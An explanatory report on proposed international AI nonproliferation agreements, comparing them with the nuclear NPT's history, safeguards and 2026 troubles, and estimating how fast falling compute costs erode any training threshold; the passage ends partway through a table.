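# AI nonproliferation agreements: securing research and sharing benefits to limit dangerous AI

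## What an AI nonproliferation agreement is

An AI nonproliferation agreement is a deal among states to stop dangerous AI systems, or the means to build them, from spreading to more actors. Members would secure the dangerous systems they already have, agree not to build or pass on certain others, and accept checks on their compliance. In return, they would receive a share of AI's benefits, in the form of access to the systems, computing power, money or technical help. No such agreement exists as of December 2026. The idea is modeled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy.

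A government whose companies lead in AI has systems to secure and benefits to share, while other governments would mostly be giving up the option of building such systems and will want to know what they get in return. Proposals differ widely in which governments they restrict and what they prohibit.

### How developers build a frontier model

The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They can write text, produce software and operate a computer, among other things. Building one takes algorithms, data and compute (processing power from specialised chips).

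Developers first pre-train the model on enormous quantities of data, usually from the internet. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers step by step so that its predictions fit the data better. Pre-training usually uses more compute than any other stage, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on the kinds of task they want it to do. Finally, they connect it to other software, such as a chat window and filters for harmful requests, to make a usable product.

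Training an AI model produces a set of numbers called the model weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Engineers don't write these numbers by hand, and nobody can reliably tell from them why the model made a particular choice. But the weights are stored as a computer file, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

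Training a frontier AI model costs far more than using one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP), according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A single use of a finished model may cost as little as a few cents, according to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024). Far more actors can therefore run a frontier model than can build one, so restricting training gives little protection once others have the weights.

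That barrier may also be getting lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after pre-training and from extra compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. An actor that obtains older weights may be able to improve them for much less than the original developer spent.

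Most users of commercial models never have access to the weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's computers and get answers back through an application programming interface (API). The developer can screen requests, refuse some of them and cut users off. As part of the bargain, an API can therefore let another country use a model without receiving its weights.

### How models and methods spread

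Theft is the most obvious route to proliferation. Hackers can take the weights from a developer's network, but in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry as much about insiders. A researcher at a US company might visit family in a rival country and find that officials there want confidential research ideas before they let the visitor leave. Even without a foreign government's involvement, an employee who believes that everyone should have the technology could put the weights online.

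Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, and anyone can then download and alter these open-weight models. Once a model's weights have been leaked or openly released, nobody can recall the copies. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect highly capable models to be openly released if governments keep regulating AI as lightly as they did in 2025.

Another route is the sale of model weights or of the chips used to train and run models. Smugglers can divert chips after a legal purchase. In distillation, someone collects a large number of a model's answers, perhaps through the ordinary API, and trains a second model on them so that it acquires some of the first one's abilities. This doesn't require access to the weights. A country or company with enough chips, data and skilled people can also develop a comparable model independently.

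Controls on chips slow a thief who steals algorithmic secrets much more than one who steals a model's weights. Someone with the weights has a finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training more efficient or models more capable, so a thief who has them must still train a model. An agreement that relied on chip controls alone would therefore leave its biggest gap in protecting against the theft of finished models.

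Analysts disagree about how well chips can serve as a control point. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, the scarce materials that governments control to limit access to nuclear weapons, and that computing power is only the closest analogue. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the analogy closer. He reports that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while one to three companies handle many of the steps in making AI chips. However, O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, concedes that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does.

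These points are compatible, because concentrated production makes chips easy to count as they leave the factory, while their many uses make it costly to deny them to anyone. Belfield's case also assumes that progress will keep requiring ever more compute. He writes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, removed that need.

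### Keeping AI from terrorists, and persuading states to forgo it

"Nonproliferation" covers two aims that people often treat as one: keeping dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists, and persuading governments that could build or buy it not to do so.

Rival powers can share the first aim while agreeing on little else. Hendrycks and colleagues note that after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its loose uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country gained from letting unknown groups get them. They expect the United States and China to have the same shared interest in securing AI chips and model weights that would help someone make a biological weapon. Neither government would have to give up its own models.

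The choice of aim also determines how strong the security must be. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to be able to withstand well-resourced terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders, but they think keeping out the most capable states is implausible. Trying to do so could take years and would drive away foreign researchers on whom US companies depend. At most of those companies, they say, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. Between superpowers, they rely on deterrence, in which each side can sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Barnett and Scher note that this awkwardly requires security in the leading projects to be strong enough to stop non-state thieves but weak enough for rival governments to observe and interfere.

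The second aim requires members to give up far more. A government that forgoes advanced AI may lose military strength and economic growth, and it comes to depend on the countries that keep the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the smaller states that renounced nuclear weapons relied on security guarantees from the great powers, and that states such as Ukraine may seek dangerous technologies of their own as that arrangement weakens. Belfield expects resentment from large importers of advanced chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, if an agreement limits their supply. Benefit sharing is meant to compensate governments for these losses. A government needs little incentive to keep weapons-grade AI from terrorists, who threaten it too, but it has good reason to ask for a lot before it renounces a source of power that others retain.

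The two aims get confused partly because the same measures serve both. Better security for model weights keeps out terrorist groups and, if it is good enough, foreign intelligence services. Small hostile states make the aims even harder to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues group these states with terrorists as "rogue actors", but the states are unlikely to accept the label or the treatment that comes with it.

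### Limits that bind the leaders too

A pure nonproliferation regime limits how many actors have a technology but lets those who have it keep developing it. This is enough if the danger is who might get hold of AI, but it does little if the danger comes from the leading projects themselves, for instance because their developers lose control of what they build.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, take the second view. They think developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) before someone creates it. Their draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone, including the United States and China. The largest runs of 2025 were about a hundred times that size, so the leaders would have to return to smaller runs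 as well as stop scaling up. They could keep using existing AI. Nonproliferation toward other countries would be one part of the scheme.

Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish such "verifiable limits" from nonproliferation, although the nuclear example makes the two seem closely linked. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, operates differently for countries that have nuclear weapons than for those that don't.

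### The case for "NPT+", and its authors' doubts

Emery-Xu and colleagues arrive at nonproliferation by process of elimination. They sort the ways of governing AI by who enforces the rules and by whether the rules apply to its development, spread or use. They argue that professional norms are too weak when breaking them makes a company rich or a state powerful, and that national regulation works for many uses of AI but falters where countries gain by undercutting one another. That leaves arrangements among states, where they see "only one multilateral option with a strong historical precedent", which is nonproliferation.

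Under a proposal called NPT+, a small club of major powers would keep the AI technology and stop it from spreading further. Its members would agree on norms for using it, and countries outside the club would receive economic compensation, possibly including access to the AI through APIs.

A nonproliferation agreement appeals to major powers because it preserves their lead. Cheating also matters less, because a tenth nuclear-armed state upsets the balance of power much less than the first did. Tracking goods across borders is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country. Some versions of such an agreement do not need general consent. The United States, for example, began restricting exports of advanced chips largely on its own.

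In a list of arms control treaties going back to 1868, Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. Much of the argument rests on this finding. When the major powers banned biological weapons in 1972, they already had nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union violated the ban anyway. The United States left its treaty with Moscow on missile defences once they began to look workable.

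The argument depends heavily on the phrase about substitutes. The same list includes the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which provided for inspections, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive verification. Presumably neither counts as a precedent because the powers had other missiles and bombs to fall back on. The record does suggest that leaders rarely agree to limits that would hurt them, but with so few comparable cases, it is weak evidence that they never would.

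Emery-Xu and colleagues have several doubts about their candidate, NPT+. Excluded countries bear economic costs and will protest, while companies in the leading countries will want to sell to them. This pressure grows when the threat seems to recede, as it did after the Cold War, when the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the strict Western system of export controls. Great powers also tend to overlook violations by friendly states. AI is probably harder to monitor than nuclear technology, except perhaps for chips. They see no way for NPT+ to avoid dividing the world into haves and have-nots, though access to AI's economic benefits could soften the division.

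Whether such an agreement is feasible also depends partly on whether countries can enjoy the benefits of AI without receiving the technology or inputs that carry the major risks. If the chips that ordinary economies run on are also sufficient for advanced AI, an agreement that restricts chips becomes difficult or impossible to construct. Partly restricting access to compute could even make things worse, because a state with less compute and a serious security problem may skimp on safety to keep up.

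The most important doubt Emery-Xu and colleagues raise is whether competition inside the club would ease. Once the nuclear powers could each retaliate after a surprise attack, one more warhead added little, and the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reductions. AI may or may not level off in this way. Developers might find a class of systems they can reliably control, with only modest gains to be had from riskier ones, and then keeping the club small could be enough for safety. If each advance keeps rewarding those who take risks, a small club only reduces the number of developers taking them, and one eventually causes a disaster for everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+ the most feasible of the multilateral regimes, but they also say it is too soon to tell whether NPT+, verified limits or an international monopoly on advanced AI is most feasible.

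### The main proposals

The proposals that come up most often differ in whether they focus on restraining states or on keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors. Under O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and jointly keep high-risk systems from non-members. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would allow large imports of the most advanced chips only to countries that comply with an international agency's safeguards. MIRI's draft takes state restraint furthest, since the United States and China would give up the race to superintelligence themselves before holding the rest of the world to the same limits. The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses on rogue actors, and would deny chips, weights and dangerous capabilities to terrorists and small pariah states while the great powers deter one another.

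## The nuclear bargain and what it achieved

The NPT came after a more ambitious plan had failed, and governments have had to repair it more than once. Its record is the best evidence on whether countries will forgo a powerful technology in return for help with its peaceful uses.

### From international ownership to a trade

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government was seriously considering giving them up. That March a State Department committee produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report. As Miller (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the committee concluded that the industry needed to make bombs was the same one people everywhere would want for raising their standard of living, so inspectors could hardly ban its military use and permit its civilian use. It therefore wanted an international authority to control the world's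 uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself.

Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added penalties for cheating that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and proposed that the United States give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted disarmament first and controls later.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the failure of the Baruch Plan. One concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement US nuclear dominance. Another also cites growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The Soviet suspicion was reasonable whatever Baruch intended, because even if the United States had kept its word, American scientists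 would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have stopped before learning how. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Britain also had the bomb by December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed a less demanding plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, agriculture and electricity generation, and no country would have to give up its weapons programme. The United States later supplied research reactors and trained scientists in dozens of countries.

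The agency opened in Vienna in 1957 as the IAEA. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and also checks that nobody diverts it to weapons, two jobs that can conflict. US officials already saw their exports as a source of leverage. According to a 1957 report for the National Security Council, quoted by Miller, American leadership in peaceful atomic energy was expected to make other countries more willing to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to detect diversion. But at first the IAEA could inspect only the projects that governments placed under its supervision, so a country could run an uninspected reactor alongside an inspected one.

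The NPT closed that gap for its members. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened it for signature on 1 July 1968. According to one study in Hatz's review, such a treaty became possible only once the superpowers could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

### What each side promised

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. Six of the treaty's eleven articles contain most of the bargain. The full text is in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

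Countries without the bomb give up the most. Under Article II they may not make nuclear weapons, accept them or seek help in making them. Under Article III they must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including material they produced themselves. The nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I not to transfer their weapons or help countries without the bomb get it. They don't have to open their own facilities to inspectors, but every member, including these five, must make sure that safeguards cover the nuclear material and specialised equipment it exports to countries without the bomb.

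In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires members that can help others with it to do so, with particular regard for poorer countries. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

One half of this exchange is much more precise than the other. An inspector can establish whether uranium is missing from a store. But Article IV doesn't specify how much help a country should receive, so nobody can establish whether it has received enough, and Article VI has no deadline. Critics noticed this at once. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

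One of the treaty's promised benefits never arrived. In the 1960s engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals, and Article V promised countries without the bomb this service at a low price that excluded research costs. Peaceful explosions turned out to have little practical value. An agreement that lists its benefits in advance can easily promise things nobody wants later.

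Article IV also lets a member get close to a weapon without breaking the treaty. Miller points out that the right to peaceful technology can cover plants for enriching uranium and for reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Both kinds of plant can also produce material for bombs.

Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must explain what those events are, but no other country has to accept the explanation. The treaty doesn't require a country that leaves to return the reactors, materials or know-how it received as a member.

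Members originally agreed to the treaty for 25 years, after which they would decide whether to continue. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The non-nuclear members lost one of their few means of pressure, because they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Changing the text is close to impossible because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board.

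### How safeguards work, and how governments repaired them

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and measure on site, and they leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves the material between visits. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough that someone might be able to make a bomb. It tries to inspect often enough to notice a loss of that size before anyone could turn the material into a weapon.

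*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists the ability to detect a significant violation, the timeliness of detection and the response as factors in whether an agreement is viable. The IAEA controls only detection. If it finds a violation, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto action.

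India exposed the first large gap in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT, and it described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for nuclear exports to keep buyers from turning to the least demanding seller. Its guidelines call for exports to be placed under IAEA safeguards and for buyers to commit to using them peacefully.

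A country outside the treaty could still buy civilian nuclear technology while accepting inspections only on what it bought. It got much of the benefit of membership without giving up the option of a bomb. In 1978 the United States stopped exporting to countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and according to Miller the Suppliers Group followed in 1992. So for more than two decades after 1968, many suppliers did not limit civilian technology to countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule at the urging of the United States.

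Iraq, a member of the treaty, exposed a different gap. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret, while IAEA inspectors kept checking the material it had declared. US intelligence missed the programme partly because analysts assumed that Iraq would need a large reactor, and in 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme. Miller writes that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when inspectors dismantled the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The discovery was largely luck, since the war, Miller adds, had not been mainly about nuclear weapons.

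The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires participating countries to report much more of their nuclear-related work and give inspectors access at short notice to places beyond their declared nuclear sites. Inspectors can also take samples from surfaces, soil and water to look for traces of undeclared activity. But the protocol is a separate agreement that NPT members don't have to accept.

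### Nine nuclear-armed states instead of twenty-five

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) compares that total with the about 40 countries able to build the bomb, and calls the NPT arguably a remarkable success.

Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had the bomb before the treaty opened for signature. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and left. South Africa built a small arsenal as a non-member and dismantled it before joining in 1991. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, no country has produced nuclear weapons while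 under the treaty and its safeguards.

That is a good record, but it slightly overstates what the treaty achieved. North Korea made its first plutonium while it was still a member and tested a bomb after leaving. Kennedy's forecast is also a poor guide to what would have happened without the NPT. He was arguing for action at the time, and many countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one.

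Fuhrmann and Lupu tried in a 2016 study to separate the treaty's effect from what the countries that joined it already wanted, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. Members had an estimated 1.14% chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

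If those rates held for ten years, a non-member would have about an even chance of starting to pursue a bomb, and a member about an 11% chance. The even chance can't apply to non-members in general, since Miller lists only 17 countries that sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009. The figures are more useful for comparing similar countries than for forecasting what any one of them will do.

The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because governments choose whether to join. Some had no interest in the bomb and lost nothing by signing. Others wanted it but gave in to pressure, or signed under one leader and regretted it under the next. All of them would claim they had never wanted it. Matching can't fully correct for ambitions that governments hide, although CSIS notes that the hidden factors would have to be very strong to reverse the result. Of 13 earlier statistical studies that Fuhrmann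 and Lupu collected, only six linked the treaty to less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Countries might have learned how to build weapons from the help they received in return for restraint. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this using more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that all nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

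Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Matthew Kroenig's own research links the spread of weapons to a narrower kind of help, such as assistance with enrichment and reprocessing. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can keep the bargain safe by excluding those technologies, but if Fuhrmann is right, they can only reduce the risk.

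Miller's evidence supports a more favourable view of one large category of help, assistance with nuclear energy programmes. He counted a country as having a programme if it had a power reactor running or under construction. By that definition, 28 countries had a programme and never pursued the bomb, and several of them, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys, were in dangerous regions. Of the 17 countries that sought weapons after 1954, seven had no energy programme at the time. Only five had started an energy programme first, and of those only Argentina already had a power reactor operating. Historians still debate whether Argentina wanted a bomb. Overall, countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons or, if they did, to succeed.

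Miller agrees that power reactors give a country more technical ability, but he thinks two political effects offset this. Reactors bring foreign suppliers, known sites and inspectors, which make a secret weapons project easier to discover. They also make sanctions more painful. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so many governments depended on imports that a supplier could cut off.

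Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements and Miller studied nuclear power programs. A cooperation agreement may cover training, research reactors or fuel technology, and the recipient keeps the benefits after the supplier leaves, while a power station needs fuel and parts for decades. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, so it is strong evidence for Fuhrmann's finding but hardly any evidence against Miller's. Fuhrmann's correlation could appear even if the help changed no government's mind, since a government that already wants the option of a bomb has a reason to seek cooperation agreements. Miller could easily have missed a moderate effect, because only 17 countries sought weapons.

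Miller cites research by Brown and Kaplow that links IAEA technical aid on the fuel cycle, which includes making and processing nuclear fuel, to a higher chance that the recipient pursues nuclear weapons. Taken together, the studies support giving help that keeps the recipient dependent over help that teaches it to make the dangerous material.

### Egypt, Ukraine and North Korea

Stafford and Trager, whose paper is mainly a formal model of technology sharing, think civilian nuclear assistance was important in persuading Egypt and Ukraine not to develop or keep nuclear weapons. They also accept that alliances and their security guarantees account for part of the NPT's success.

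Egypt is weak evidence that offers of civilian nuclear help persuade states to forgo nuclear weapons. It sought the weapons without having an energy programme, and it signed the NPT in 1968 but ratified it only in 1981. Ratification made it easier to buy the Western power reactors that its government wanted. But by then Egypt had made peace with Israel, which had been its main reason for wanting a bomb, and had come to rely on American aid. Construction of its first power reactor began only in 2022. At most, the prospect of civilian help made it easier for Egypt to confirm a choice it had other reasons to make.

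Ukraine got more tangible benefits. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, though Moscow kept control of the codes needed to use them. Ukraine also had power reactors that ran on Russian fuel. In 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia and join the NPT. In exchange, Russia would supply reactor fuel to compensate for the uranium in the warheads, the United States would help pay for dismantling, and Russia, the United States and Britain would give assurances about Ukraine's security and borders.

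The fuel mattered because Ukraine needed electricity and its economy was collapsing. But keeping the warheads would have isolated a new country that needed friends, and Ukraine would first have had to gain control of them. Coercion and practical difficulty therefore explain at least as much of Ukraine's decision to give them up as the benefits do. Russia supplied the fuel but broke its security assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A government weighing a similar offer today would have good reason to ask who would enforce the security assurances.

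North Korea accepted the civilian cooperation it was offered and still built the bomb. It started building a reactor in 1980, joined the NPT in 1985 and let in inspectors only in 1992. US intelligence spotted the reactor in 1982 but did not recognise until 1984 that it was well suited to making plutonium. The inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, and the IAEA concluded that North Korea probably already had enough for one or two bombs.

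In 1994 the United States offered a separate deal, the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme and receive two power reactors of a type less suited to weapons, along with fuel oil until they were ready. Construction ran years late. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the deal fell apart. North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 2003, the only country to have done so, and tested a bomb in 2006. Each side could wait to see whether the other would deliver, and each came to believe that it wouldn't.

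Direct pressure has sometimes worked better. In the 1970s, Miller writes, the United States tried to stop exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in every case it at least partly succeeded, either blocking the sale or getting tighter safeguards. South Korea and Taiwan sought nuclear weapons but did not get them. Both relied on the United States for their defence, so it could threaten them with much more than a cut in reactor supplies. Pakistan, which was less dependent on the United States and more afraid of India, did acquire nuclear weapons.

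These cases suggest that civilian help achieved little on its own. It seems to have worked best with governments that already felt secure for other reasons, or that had a powerful ally able to punish them. The treaty probably made pressure from allies more effective, since inspections gave other governments evidence and a broken promise gave them a reason to act. Many of the remaining countries didn't build the bomb because they had little interest in it.

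### The regime in 2026

Members of the NPT meet roughly every five years to review how the treaty is working. In 2026, diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks, but the conference ended on 22 May without agreement on a final document, the third in a row to fail this way. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the eight-page draft forward because he saw no consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

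The draft said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats at the conference, the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had dropped an earlier passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its IAEA-safeguarded nuclear facilities. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

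Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". But Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks the lesson is narrower. Review conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they can't ignore them, because a single regional issue deadlocked all three. The treaty's obligations don't depend on a final document, and delegates expressed general support for the treaty throughout the conference. Still, the disagreements go beyond one sentence, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, the subjects of the original bargain.

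Events in Iran are a more serious test than the missing document. Iran has refused to let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) puts Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, based on IAEA figures. The agency's head has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but the IAEA has been unable to verify the stockpile since the bombing. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

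On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. When it last did so, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because both countries can veto its decisions. Inspectors noticed that something was wrong, but the great powers no longer agree on what to do next.

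Iran's ambassador to the IAEA says that the strikes have made safe access to the bombed sites impossible. Iran can also argue that it accepted safeguards and that two nuclear-armed states attacked the safeguarded sites anyway. Even governments that distrust Iran may wonder what protection inspections offer them. In November, Iran's parliament debated leaving the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Ebrahim Azizi, chair of its national security committee, said that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta* (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper.

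### What made the bargain enforceable

The physics of nuclear weapons has helped the NPT's inspectors and suppliers. A country that knows how a bomb works still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, known as fissile material, and neither is available in nature in a usable form. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium bomb, and separating it takes specialised equipment. Almost all plutonium comes from reactors. Inspectors can weigh both materials, and since neither can be copied, each additional bomb requires more fissile material.

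Plutonium production also requires large facilities. A reactor takes years to build, gives off heat and is visible from the air. A reprocessing plant needs heavy shielding because it handles intensely radioactive fuel. Enrichment is easier to hide. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build gas centrifuges, the machines that now do most of the world's enrichment, with almost no outward sign. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

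Inspectors can measure the difference between civilian fuel and weapons material. Most power reactors run on uranium with about 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90%. A supplier can therefore provide reactor fuel that won't work in a bomb without further enrichment. However, the same enrichment plant can make both, and most of the effort of reaching 90% goes into the early stages. Used reactor fuel also contains plutonium, which a country with a reprocessing plant can extract. For these reasons, the United States has made some partners give up fuel-making and buy their reactor fuel from others in exchange for civilian cooperation. These partners include the United Arab Emirates in 2009 and later Taiwan, as Cleary recounts in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*.

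## How long a dangerous capability can be kept from spreading

An AI nonproliferation agreement can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but it probably can't prevent it permanently. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a large factor each year, so a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Nuclear inspectors can keep using the same threshold because a plutonium bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did decades ago. Once one AI developer reaches a given level of ability, others also tend to follow within months.

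### Why the cost falls

Training a model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper because chips deliver more computation per dollar and developers find ways to reach the same ability with less computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and that the computation needed falls by a factor of about 3 a year. At that second rate, a model that took 10,000 advanced chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

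Newer estimates of the second rate are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Models within a generation of Meta's Llama family share algorithms and data but differ in training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Across three generations, ability rose by about 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (roughly 2.7). The best models were also gaining 0.297 points a year that extra compute could not explain. Achieving that gain with compute alone would have taken about 6 times as much compute, or e^(0.297/0.168), so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability was falling about sixfold a year. But the first two Llama generations give a figure of 4 or 5 and the third gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

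*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a best guess that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given AI capability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. This guess includes progress in the training that developers do after pre-training, which earlier studies mostly missed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only how quickly the compute needed to match what someone else has already achieved falls, which is the rate that matters for nonproliferation. Its data give a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how they are summarised, and its author expects about 20.

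The figure may also be lower. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes may account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers switched from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and they found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI explains that in the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extended to the largest runs, an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, the results imply a gain of only 2.23 times a year. If the finding holds, a small group benefits less from new methods than a large company does, and estimates drawn from large companies overstate how soon the group will catch up.

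### A formula for the delay

Suppose a capability costs C today, an outside actor can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of k each year. After t years the cost is C divided by k to the power t. The actor can afford the capability once that equals B, which happens after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(k) years.

If a capability costs $1 billion and a group has $1 million, the ratio of cost to budget (C/B) is 1,000. The group could afford the capability in about 6.3 years if the cost falls by a factor (k) of 3 each year, or in 3 years if k is 10.

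| Yearly fall in cost (k) | Where the figure comes from | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 10.0 |
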